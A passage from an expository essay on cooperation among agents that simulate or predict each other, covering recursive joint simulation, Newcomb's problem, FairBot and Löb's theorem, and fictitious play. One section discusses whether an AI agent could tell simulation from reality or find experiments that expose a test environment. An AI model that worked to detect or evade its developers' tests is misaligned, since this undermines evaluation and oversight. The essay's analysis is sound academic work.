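Now consider an agent that has watched any number of cooperative rounds and is tempted to defect. There is a 1% chance that it is real, in which case it gets 5. There is a 99% chance that it is a copy, in which case its defection appears in the history that the next pair of agents sees. The other player then defects at every later stage, including the real one, and the best reply is to defect too, for a payoff of 1. The expected payoff from defecting is

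0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04,

compared with 3 from cooperating. Waiting does not help. A policy of cooperating until it has seen 50 rounds and defecting from then on matters only if the device runs at least 50 simulations, which happens with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The policy yields about 1.81 overall. As in the ordinary repeated game, cooperation is stable as long as *p* is at least 1/2.

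The device makes agents uncertain about which stage counts, unlike in Demski's example. An agent that has seen five rounds still expects 99 more on average.

Unlike a player who obeys a traffic light or another correlating device, an agent here may affect the other agent's real action, because the real agent sees what the copies did. Kovarik and colleagues stress that this reason to cooperate relies on no disputed principle of decision theory. It differs from the argument that one should cooperate with a similar opponent because similar agents tend to choose alike.

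### What an agent inside should believe

The 1% in this calculation is the probability an agent assigns to being real. This is called a self-locating belief because it concerns the agent's own place in the world. An agent could know everything about the device and the procedure and still not know whether it is a copy.

Philosophers disagree about how to form self-locating beliefs. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Some philosophers hold that her probability of heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and others say 1/3. The problem is difficult because she may face exactly the same situation twice in one run of the experiment.

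An agent in recursive joint simulation is in a similar position before the device has shown it anything, because it cannot tell how many other copies are also waiting. But by the time it has to act, it has seen a particular number of rounds, *m*. In any run of the procedure, agents act after seeing exactly *m* rounds in at most one stage. The situation in which the agent acts therefore does not repeat within a run, and most of the competing methods give the same answer.

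The device runs at least *m* simulations with probability *p*^*m*. It runs exactly *m* + *n* simulations, which puts the agent *n* levels below reality, with probability *p*^(*m* + *n*)(1 − *p*). The agent has seen *m* rounds, so it divides the second probability by the first and obtains *p*^*n*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.99, it assigns 1% to being real, 0.99% to being one level below reality, and so on, however many rounds it has seen. A player in a repeated game assigns the same probabilities to having no more rounds, one more round, and so on.

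Generalised single halfing, which favours possible worlds in which an agent acts fewer times, gives different results from the other methods. Kovarik and colleagues object that its results are odd even in ordinary games. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, a player who uses this method and sees that she is in the first round would assign a probability of only 1/3 to a second round. The agreement among the other methods also depends on when the agents make decisions. If agents had to consent to each simulation before it ran, they would face that choice several times without being able to tell the occasions apart, and these methods would again give different results.

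The calculation assumes that a copy cares only about what happens in reality. By contrast, the philosopher Adam Elga describes a case in which someone has reason to give in to a threat because he may be a copy that will be tortured if he refuses. An agent that doesn't care what happens to it inside a simulation would have no such reason. Recursive joint simulation works even for such agents, because a copy's action affects the real outcome.

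### Could an agent tell that it is real?

If real agents could tell they were real, they would be in the same position as agents who have watched a single simulation, and would defect. The theorem therefore requires simulations that agents cannot distinguish from reality. Kovarik and colleagues consider two reasons to doubt that such simulations are possible.

One objection is that an agent may in principle be able to tell whether it is being simulated. For example, if no simulation can be conscious, a conscious agent might conclude that it is real. But an AI agent receives its entire environment as a stream of bits, which a simulator can also supply, and a copy runs on a computer in the same way as the original. Even if conscious agents could tell the difference, simpler agents could not. Developers already test simpler agents in simulations that the agents cannot distinguish from real use,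 and a programmer could make such an agent take its uncertainty into account.

The other reason is practical: a capable agent might find an experiment that exposes the simulation. Whether this is a problem depends on the task. Suppose Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did. They authorise Cecile, whom they both trust, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that takes the results of earlier simulations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the recursive procedure on the two programs and donates the amounts that the outermost copies return. As long as her computer is secure, the programs cannot tell which copies are real, because their only input is the results of earlier simulations.

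The task would be much harder if the programs had to pay from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, because Cecile would need to imitate the banks' systems without the programs detecting it. Kovarik and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation and leave it to future work. Their reply is convincing for agents in a small, closed environment, but gives little assurance about agents that exchange a lot of information with the outside world.

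### Three or more players

Recursive joint simulation needs a device that all the players trust. Cooper and colleagues ask how much programs can achieve by simulating each other separately instead. They start with the problem that Oesterheld's program does not work well with more than two players.

Suppose that each of three programs cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of its opponents. Each simulation may start two more. Let *h* be the probability that the whole process stops. It stops immediately with probability ε, and otherwise both branches have to stop, so

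*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

When ε is less than 1/2, the solution that applies is *h* = ε/(1 − ε), so with ε = 0.01, the programs have about a 1% chance of ever finishing.

A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone else, but it fails when a punisher has to know who is to blame. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to the others. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other, or do nothing. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, she cannot tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

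Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program work out its own round before it simulates anyone. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds its round by counting the numbers before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.01 and the sequence begins 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.004, the program is in round 3. It then simulates every player's program in rounds 0, 1 and 2 by giving them the sequence with numbers removed from the front. A program that receives the sequence from 0.004 onward is in round 0 and makes its opening move without simulating. A program that receives it from 0.8 onward is in round 1.

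The process has to stop because every simulation is in an earlier round than the program that runs it. A simulated program cannot detect whether numbers have been removed from its sequence, so it cannot determine whether it is real. Each program has access to the complete history, so it can identify the first player to deviate and play grim trigger. Programs also have private random numbers, which might differ between simulation and reality. If a program uses them, the others can observe only that it has done so, and can punish it for this.

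The folk theorem holds for these programs with any number of players if ε is small enough, a condition that replaces the requirement that *p* be close to 1. Cooper and colleagues describe the programs as roughly a decentralised version of recursive joint simulation, in which the shared random numbers replace the device.

### Storing the results

The programs stop with probability 1, but without a further measure they take too long. In a three-player game, a program in round 10 directly runs 30 simulations, three for each earlier round. The simulated programs run their own simulations, so the total is 4¹⁰ − 1, or more than a million. High rounds are rare, but if ε is less than 1/2 for at least two of the programs, the expected running time is still infinite.

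Nearly all these runs are repeats, because each earlier round has only three distinct simulations. If the programs store and reuse each result, the million runs in round 10 drop to 30. The expected running time is then finite and grows only polynomially as ε gets smaller, provided the strategies are quick to compute.

The players also have to obtain the shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could choose a random string of bits and include it in her program. The programs would combine all the strings to generate a common sequence. No player could bias the sequence by changing her own string if the others chose theirs uniformly. But strings of fixed length can produce only finitely many sequences, so there must be a highest possible round. A program that recognised this round could safely defect, because it could not be running in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues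 hope that long strings would make this round too hard to find, but they do not prove it.

### Three pirates without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random sequence, the folk theorem fails. The example that shows this involves three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer, with the following results:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
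- If any pirates defect, up to two defectors, taken in numerical order, get 14 each and everyone else gets 0, unless at least two pirates have hired lawyers.
- If at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- If only one pirate hires a lawyer and nobody defects, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10. If someone defects, a single lawyer makes no difference.

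With shared random numbers, the pirates can all cooperate. Each program cooperates if it has seen only cooperation and hires a lawyer otherwise. A pirate who always defects gets 14 in round 0, before anyone has seen her defect, and 9 in every later round, because the other two hire lawyers together. She gains nothing if 14ε + 9(1 − ε) ≤ 10, that is, if ε ≤ 1/5. Cooper and colleagues show that the same bound deters every other deviation.

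Without shared numbers, the other pirates cannot coordinate their response as reliably. Pirate 1 can submit a program that reads the number just after the ones that determine its round, defects if this number is below 3/4, and cooperates otherwise. Pirate 2's program simulates all the earlier rounds from its own sequence. Pirate 1's program reads the same number in each of these rounds, so in the simulation it either defects in every round or cooperates in every round. Pirate 3's program does the same with a different sequence. Each program observes defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does.

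If the other two respond to defection with lawyers, both have to see it. This happens with probability 9/16 at most, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise she gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, or 13 on average. Her expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, she still gets 14 whenever she really defects. She gets 10 if she cooperates and neither of the others has seen a defection, which has probability 1/64. Otherwise she gets nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore about 10.66. Mixing the two responses is no better at deterring her, so pirate 1 always gets more than the 10 she would get by cooperating.

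### Could cleverer simulation help?

Other programs can sometimes enforce outcomes that these cannot. Suppose that player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps all $6. Let *f* be the probability that player 2's program returns the money. If player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the $3 only if the simulation returns the money, player 2's expected payoff is *f*(6 − 4*f*). Player 2's best choice is *f* = 3/4, which yields $2.25, while always returning the money yields only $2. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the money, player 2's expected payoff is *f*²(6 − 4*f*). This is largest at *f* = 1, so player 2 does best by always returning the money.

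The pirates cannot escape in this way. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the other programs only by running them, excluding those that use not halting as a threat. Each such program has a depth, the length of the longest chain of nested simulations it starts, which corresponds to its round in a repeated game. If a player deviates only at depth *t* and beyond, another program can detect this only if its own depth is at least *t* + 1.

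Suppose some set of these programs sustained cooperation among the pirates. Let *t* be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects whenever she reaches it. The other pirates cannot deter her by defecting in return, since she would still get at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. Lawyers can deter her only if pirate 2 notices often enough. Even if pirate 3 always noticed, pirate 2 would have to reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at that depth, and by the same reasoning pirate 1 would have to reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of *t* as the largest such depth. Therefore, no programs of this kind can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium.

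The folk theorem holds without shared random numbers for games with additively separable payoffs, if the players can reach the given payoffs by choosing their actions independently. Payoffs are additively separable when each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on a single player's action. The payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions coincide. The payoffs in the pirates' game are not additively separable, because one lawyer is useless without another.

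The game in which player 1 moves money between players 2 and 3 is additively separable. Suppose player 1 penalises whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once they have seen a defection. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, her expected gain is 5*q*, because she takes 8 instead of 3. Each of the others notices with probability at least *q*(1 − ε) and then makes her lose 3. She does not benefit from defecting if 5*q* ≤ 6*q*(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 1/6. The two punishments need not happen together, because the losses add up.

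### What the proofs assume

The assumptions vary between the procedures, but the main ones are these:

- Every stage involves exact copies of the real agents or programs, facing the same base game with the same payoffs.
- Chance decides whether there is another stage, and the players cannot influence or foresee the decision. The process stops with probability 1.
- Agents cannot tell a simulation from reality by any means, including the time of day or the computing power available to them.
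- In recursive joint simulation, copies care only about the real outcome and are rational. In program games, only the players who submit the programs have to be rational.
- For the full folk theorems, all players see the same complete history, either on a shared device or through simulations that use shared random numbers.
- The chance of another stage is high enough for the payoffs in question, and every player gets strictly more than her minmax value.
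- The programs halt when they meet. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined if they do not, so a player cannot profit by threatening to run for ever.
- Each strategy is computable, and the programs can compare a random number with ε instantly. There is no fixed limit on the number of simulations.

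## The case against: mutual prediction without repetition

The equivalence theorem covers agents who know they may be inside a simulation. Most agents who predict each other are not in that position, and several accounts of what they should do involve no earlier rounds. On the simplest account, the game happens once, and a player cannot influence the other's choice and should defect.

### A prediction that nobody can change

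The standard case is Newcomb's problem. A person may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. "One-boxers" leave the thousand because people who leave it usually get the million. "Two-boxers" take both boxes because the million is already either there or not.

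Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the Dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines his $1,000. If both decline, each has $1,000,000, and if both take the money, each has $1,000. If only one takes it, he has $1,001,000 and the other has nothing.

To show that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same, Lewis removed the inessential parts of Newcomb's story. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that the million depends on a process that could be used to predict the choice. Lewis's best example of such a process is a simulation, in which a replica of the chooser faces a replica of her predicament. The replica could be a pattern of bits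 or beads on an abacus, but the easiest one to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

The replica need not be very accurate. If it makes the same choice as the chooser with probability *q*, leaving the thousand has an expected value of 1,000,000*q*, and taking it has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*). Leaving it has the higher expected value once *q* exceeds 0.5005. Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that the two would decide alike, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million.

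Lewis's argument is much older than Demski's picture but applies directly to it. Suppose agent B plays tit for tat and both agents act after five units of thinking time. B's move then depends on what A would do after four. When A decides at the fifth, it can no more change that fact than it can change what someone put in a box yesterday. Calling the fact "earlier in logical time" only restates that A's decision can't affect it. A can therefore defect at the last moment and get a payoff of 5.

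Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, argues that leaving the thousand appeals to so many people because the story is ambiguous. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced it to the literature, did not specify whether the encounter happens once or many times. According to the paper, two-boxers are right that one should take both boxes in a single encounter, and their opponents are right that it is better to leave the thousand because they have an indefinitely repeated encounter in mind.

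The size of the prizes makes this diagnosis more plausible. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box until the person first takes the thousand, and never again. Taking the thousand brings an extra $1,000 once and costs $999,000 in every later round, so leaving it is better whenever the continuation probability is above 1/1,000. Anyone who half-consciously imagines another round will therefore feel strongly inclined to take only the opaque box. A defender of the single-play account can explain the appeal of logical time in the same way, by saying that people imagine the game many times and carry over a conclusion that holds only if they will be paid many times.

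Schmidt-Petri adds that an accurate prediction needs no supernatural explanation. The Dilemma is symmetric, so two players who maximise their payoffs will behave alike, whether they meet once or repeatedly. This explains why a predictor is right about rational people, but not how it can tell, in single encounters, who will leave the thousand and who will take it, as most versions of the story assume. Newcomb's story also gives the predictor no payoffs, so anyone who treats the predictor as a player has to supply some.

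Lewis's own example raises a different difficulty, because he did not ask whether the person deciding might be the replica. Suppose she gives this a probability *r* and cares only about how much money the original receives. If she is the original, taking the thousand gains $1,000, and if she is the replica, it costs the original $1,000,000. She should leave it if *r* is greater than 1/1,001. This reasoning is entirely causal. The case for taking both boxes assumes that her choice does not affect the million, and she cannot be sure of that if she might be the replica. Recursive joint simulation relies on the same uncertainty, so Lewis's argument does not refute it, though the argument still applies to an agent who knows that her decision is the real one.

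### Similar reasoners

Other theorists accept that the game is played once and that no signal passes between the players, yet still recommend cooperation. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues reproduce J. V. Howard's later statement of the argument. The row player observes that the column player is very similar to him and in the same situation. He reasons that they will make the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. With the payoffs used here, he is therefore choosing between 3 and 1, and should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

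Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* illustrates the link with two pocket calculators, one on Earth and the other on Mars. Both give 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, although no signal could pass between them in time. Voting is a similar case with many people. If a vote counts only when it alone changes the result, then each of the winner's supporters swings an election won by 8,001 votes to 8,000, but none of them swings one won by 8,003 to 8,000. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes this way of counting as odd and groups elections with Newcomb's problem, because other people reason much as the voter does.

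Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* proposes a solution concept in which a player's expectation of the other's action can vary with her own action. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers disobeying the device holds that expectation fixed. In a dependency equilibrium, she chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that she takes it. If cooperating makes it certain that the other player cooperates, and defecting makes it certain that he defects, she compares a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation is the best dependency equilibrium of the single-play Dilemma for both players. Spohn acknowledged that such equilibria seem to conflict with ordinary ideas of causation, and tried to remove the conflict by having the agent include her own present and future decisions in her causal picture of the situation.

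This account avoids several problems with the repeated-game picture. The players don't need to agree on a sequence of stages or work out what the other does, and a known last round makes no difference because there are no rounds. The account also applies to two people in separate rooms with no spare computing power.

Lewis granted that the players are similar but denied that this gives either of them a reason to cooperate, so the argument from similarity persuades only people who already reject his view of rational choice. It is also unclear how similar the players must be. Hofstadter thought comparable intelligence was enough, which LaVictoire and colleagues describe as controversial. Two equally clever people may still differ over Newcomb's problem, and each then has evidence that the other will choose differently.

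### A loop with a consistent solution

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes four ways information can flow between two decisions. Neither player knows the other's choice, A knows B's, B knows A's, or each can respond to the other's. In the last case the decisions form a loop, and neither comes first. A solution is a pair of actions consistent with both players' rules, much as a solution to two simultaneous equations satisfies both.

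A Nash equilibrium is circular in a weaker sense. Players in an ordinary simultaneous game cannot respond to each other's actual choices, though in equilibrium neither would want to change their own choice after learning the other's. In a loop of mutual prediction, each player has already learned the other's choice and responded to it. This is why two programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

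Some loops have no consistent solution in definite actions. Reflective oracles deal with these loops by randomising. Such an oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even when those programs consult the oracle themselves. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, because a yes would make the program output 0 and a no would make it output 1. If the oracle instead answers yes or no at random with equal chances, the two outputs are equally likely, and the definition of the oracle permits either answer in a tie.

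Consistency alone does not produce cooperation. An agent that asks an oracle how likely its opponent is to cooperate and picks the best reply will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the answer. In Chicken, the consistent solutions for two such agents are the three Nash equilibria, and consistency does not determine which one they play. LaVictoire and colleagues raise the same problem for an earlier proposal to search directly for consistent pairs of strategies. Many interesting cases have several such pairs or none, so the search does not amount to an algorithm for playing the game.

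According to Fortnow (2008), Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem that holds "even in a one-shot game" when the players are programs with access to each other's code. Fortnow extended the result to more general programs whose payoffs shrink as they use more computing time. Having many equilibria, some cooperative and some very unfair, is therefore no sign that a game is repeated.

### FairBot against itself

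FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will and otherwise defects, is a good test of these accounts. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in 2012, although mutual defection also looks consistent and might seem the likely result if each program waits for the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a suitable formal system proves "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" for any statement S, it also proves S.

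Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of S in Peano arithmetic, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. This implication can itself be proved in Peano arithmetic from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves S, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

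1. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then S". It can also check the proof of L, and so prove "L is provable". Together these give a proof of S.
2. By assumption, if S is provable then S is true. The system has therefore established that if L is provable, then S.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
4. Since it has a proof of L, it can also prove that L is provable, and by the second step S follows.

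Nothing in this argument is a shorter or simpler version of the game. Neither program runs the other, and there is no opening move. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, Löb's theorem illustrates the self-reference that occurs when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group in Berkeley.)

Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but two FairBots that examine only proofs up to some length *k* still cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The result is surprising because, to prove that its opponent finds a proof, FairBot might have to reproduce a search as long as its own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports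 that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

FairBot gives the similarity account only limited support. When the two programs are identical, treating their actions as the same shortens the proof that they cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues call this identity "a tidy logical accident" and also give a proof that does not use it. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that search for proofs in different formal systems. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which is nothing like it. Cooperation depends on what a program can prove about its opponent. LaVictoire and colleagues still think the result supports some of the intuitions behind superrationality.

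Someone who agrees with Lewis can accept the result too. The people who submit the programs choose them before play, and a change in one person's program changes what the other's program does. A submitter who faces FairBot can never get more than 3, since FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Submitting FairBot is then a best reply for ordinary causal reasons. This does not imply that two people should cooperate in the Dilemma when neither can see how the other decides.

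### The same program as grim trigger

Demski describes FairBot differently in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, using a method that resembles a repeated game to calculate what such programs do. The method assigns each statement a truth value in round 0, then in round 1, and so on. In any round, "S is provable" counts as true if and only if S was true in every earlier round. FairBot's rule then becomes "cooperate if the opponent has cooperated in every earlier round", which is grim trigger.

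The rounds never end, and the program's real action is the one they settle on. The table applies the rule to four matches. In each cell, the first letter is the first program's action and the second is its opponent's.

| Match | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Real actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot against a constant defector | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
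| ContrarianBot against itself | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot against a consistency checker | C, D | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |

In round 0 there are no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating with a copy of itself, since the copy has cooperated in every earlier round. Against a constant defector, it defects from round 1 on because its opponent defected in round 0.

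ContrarianBot, an example from *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Against itself it cannot find such a proof, because the proof would make both copies defect and its conclusion would then be false. Both copies therefore cooperate, although neither can prove that the other will. Demski's rule gives the same result, because after the defection in round 0, "the other cooperates" never again counts as provable, so both programs cooperate in every later round.

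The consistency checker in the last row cooperates unless Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it always cooperates in reality. FairBot still defects against it, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Math for AI safety* derives as a special case of Löb's theorem. In the table, the checker defects in round 0, when even a contradiction counts as provable, and FairBot defects in every later round as a result.

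The rounds also help to explain PrudentBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues designed to defect against programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a constant defector. For the second proof, it may also use the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, two PrudentBots would defect against each other. In Demski's terms, the axiom makes PrudentBot ignore round 0, in which PrudentBot itself cooperates with the constant defector. Two copies that took that round into account would each treat the other as a program that cooperates with anyone.

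The two readings therefore agree on what the programs do, even beyond the simplest cases. They also agree that no program receives a payoff in any round before the answer settles. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* presents the loop reading, but its author, in a comment on it, expects a strong correspondence between programs that respond only to predicted actions and repeated-game equilibria that can form a stable loop.

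Interpretations of the rounds differ. Demski treats them as experience. He writes that even agents that reason by logic run simple learning algorithms that update on possibilities within logic. On the loop reading, the rounds are only a method of calculation. FairBot never cooperates with a constant defector, and the C in round 0 means only that nothing has yet ruled cooperation out. The essay *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* interprets the steps of a closely related calculation as levels of imagination, starting with base reality, then an agent's image of its opponent, then that imagined opponent's image of the agent.

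The loop reading fits FairBot better, for two reasons that neither side gives. First, the rounds do not match the time FairBot spends searching for proofs. A machine that lists theorems from the shortest proof upward takes some time to reach "both FairBots cooperate", and until then it has proved nothing about their actions. In the table, however, they cooperate from the start. The rounds therefore cannot be the same game with less time to search, which is what Demski's original argument treats as the past.

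The other reason is that the incentives differ. In an ordinary repeated game, a defector gains at once and loses later, but FairBot's opponent faces no such trade-off. An opponent that cooperates for a thousand rounds and then defects for ever ends up with mutual defection and gains nothing on the way. This is like a repeated game between infinitely patient players, and the threshold of 1/2 that makes grim trigger stable in the Dilemma does not apply. The table shows how to work out FairBot's action, but the reason to submit FairBot is that the opponent's code determines that action.

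### What makes a stage a round

*Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) describes agents that respond to how others behave in different contexts. Demski's shorter games are such contexts, so a loop reading can include them without calling them rounds. Whether they should be called rounds depends on whether they give an agent the incentives of a repeated game.

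Nobody in this literature offers a general test. The equivalence proof for recursive joint simulation suggests one, however, since each of its main assumptions supplies something that a player in a repeated game takes for granted. On this reconstruction, a stage counts as a round only if it meets four conditions:

- The same policy governs it and the real decision.
- Later stages observe what happens in it.
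- The agent in it cares about the final payoff.
- The agent in it cannot tell that it is not the final stage.

The table compares three cases: Demski's informal picture, Oesterheld's program that copies a simulation of its opponent, and recursive joint simulation. The verdicts on Demski's picture are inferences from his examples.

| Condition | Demski's picture | Oesterheld's program | Recursive joint simulation |
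|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Later stages observe it | In summary | Previous round only | Full history |
| Cares about the final payoff | Not specified | The person who submits it does | Yes, by assumption |
| Cannot tell it is not final | Only if the stopping time is uncertain | Yes | Yes, by assumption |

Unless the earlier and later stages share a policy, the earlier stage is only evidence about someone else. An agent with three units of thinking time may run the same code as an agent with five, and then a single rule can cover both. But Demski also counts similar problems as part of the logical past. In his example, Paul Ekman learns about the hitchhiker from other people's faces. The hitchhiker cannot improve his prospects by changing what those people did. Lewis would insist that their actions are fixed for him, however well they predict his own.

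By observing earlier stages, an agent can reward or punish its opponent in later ones. Oesterheld's program observes one round, which is enough for tit for tat, but a single defection may not show up in the statistical summary Demski describes. The opponent must also be observing the same stages, and it won't be if the two agents use different logical clocks.

The condition about payoffs is easy to overlook. If an agent that has thought for three units believes it is playing a three-unit game, it will try to do well in that game, where defection is dominant. It has no interest in the five-unit game played by its better-informed successor. Logical inductors that consider only the payoff of their current decision have this problem. An updateless agent could avoid it by choosing one policy for all stages, based on what it expects at the real stage.

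An agent that knows it is not at the final stage loses nothing by cooperating, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what it will do when payoffs count. Demski's example has this problem, as well as the temptation to defect at a known final stage, unless the agents are uncertain when thinking will stop.

The last condition matters less in games with several equilibria. Suppose two drivers in Chicken watch a single simulation of themselves, and everyone knows which stage is real. They can agree that the row driver will go straight if the simulated drivers chose the same action, and the column driver will if they chose different ones. If each simulated driver is equally likely to pick either action, neither can change the odds by choosing differently. The real drivers then follow the agreement because each outcome it prescribes is an equilibrium of the real game. The simulated stage serves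 as a coin toss that changes what the real drivers do without giving them any of the rewards or punishments of a repeated game.

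## Whether results about learning carry over

A stage of reasoning in which nobody can reward or punish what happens is not a full round, but an agent may still learn from it what its opponent tends to do. Game theorists' theorems about learning from repeated play assume enough rounds, the right kind of feedback and opponents that a player can learn to predict. Stages of reasoning may meet only some of these conditions.

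### Imagined play

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way to compute equilibria of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes the procedure. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as the other's fixed strategy, and plays the best reply to it. Both then update their counts and repeat. One person can run the procedure on paper for both players before they play a real game.

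In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve with probability *q* gets 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* on average by swerving and 5*q* by going straight, so she goes straight if *q* is above 1/3. In the left half of the table, both drivers start with a count of 1 for "swerve" and 0.5 for "straight", as if they had already seen the other make those moves that many times. In the right half, only the column driver's starting count for "straight" is different, at 1.25. The beliefs are each driver's probability that the other will swerve.

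| Round | Same start: belief of each | Same start: both drivers | Different start: row's belief, column's belief | Different start: row, column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | Straight | 0.67, 0.44 | Straight, straight |
| 2 | 0.40 | Straight | 0.40, 0.31 | Straight, swerve |
| 3 | 0.29 | Swerve | 0.57, 0.24 | Straight, swerve |
| 4 | 0.44 | Straight | 0.67, 0.19 | Straight, swerve |
| 5 | 0.36 | Straight | 0.73, 0.16 | Straight, swerve |
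| 6 | 0.31 | Swerve | 0.77, 0.14 | Straight, swerve |

If the drivers start with different beliefs, they settle on one of the game's definite equilibria after a single crash, and a small difference in those beliefs decides who gives way. If they start with the same beliefs, they repeat the cycle of straight, straight, swerve for ever. Each swerves a third of the time, the same frequency as in the mixed equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues cite a proof that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in almost all games with two players and two actions. But these drivers always act alike, so they crash in two rounds out of three and average a payoff of 1, compared with 5/3 if they randomised independently at the same frequencies. Neither driver notices, because the counts don't record which actions coincide.

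Ken Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) treats players as computing machines that predict each other by modelling each other's reasoning. Binmore called this route to equilibrium "eductive", in contrast to an "evolutive" route, in which players adjust by trial and error. Self-reference limits the eductive route, since no machine can correctly predict every possible opponent.

In Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), each player starts with tentative probabilities for her own actions, which both players know. She calculates what each action would earn against the other's probabilities and shifts some probability towards the better ones. Both know the rule for these shifts, so each can work out the other's new probabilities and deliberate again. Under one of Skyrms's rules, with a moderate speed of adjustment, two drivers who start with a 50% chance of swerving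 move to 40%, 37% and 36%, approaching 1/3. If one driver starts slightly more inclined to go straight, she ends up going straight and the other swerves.

These models have many steps, but at each step a player considers only which action would give the highest payoff in a single game. Their resting points are therefore equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, fictitious play produces defection from the first round, whatever the initial counts.

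### A learner also teaches

Shoham and colleagues use a small game to show what this leaves out. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

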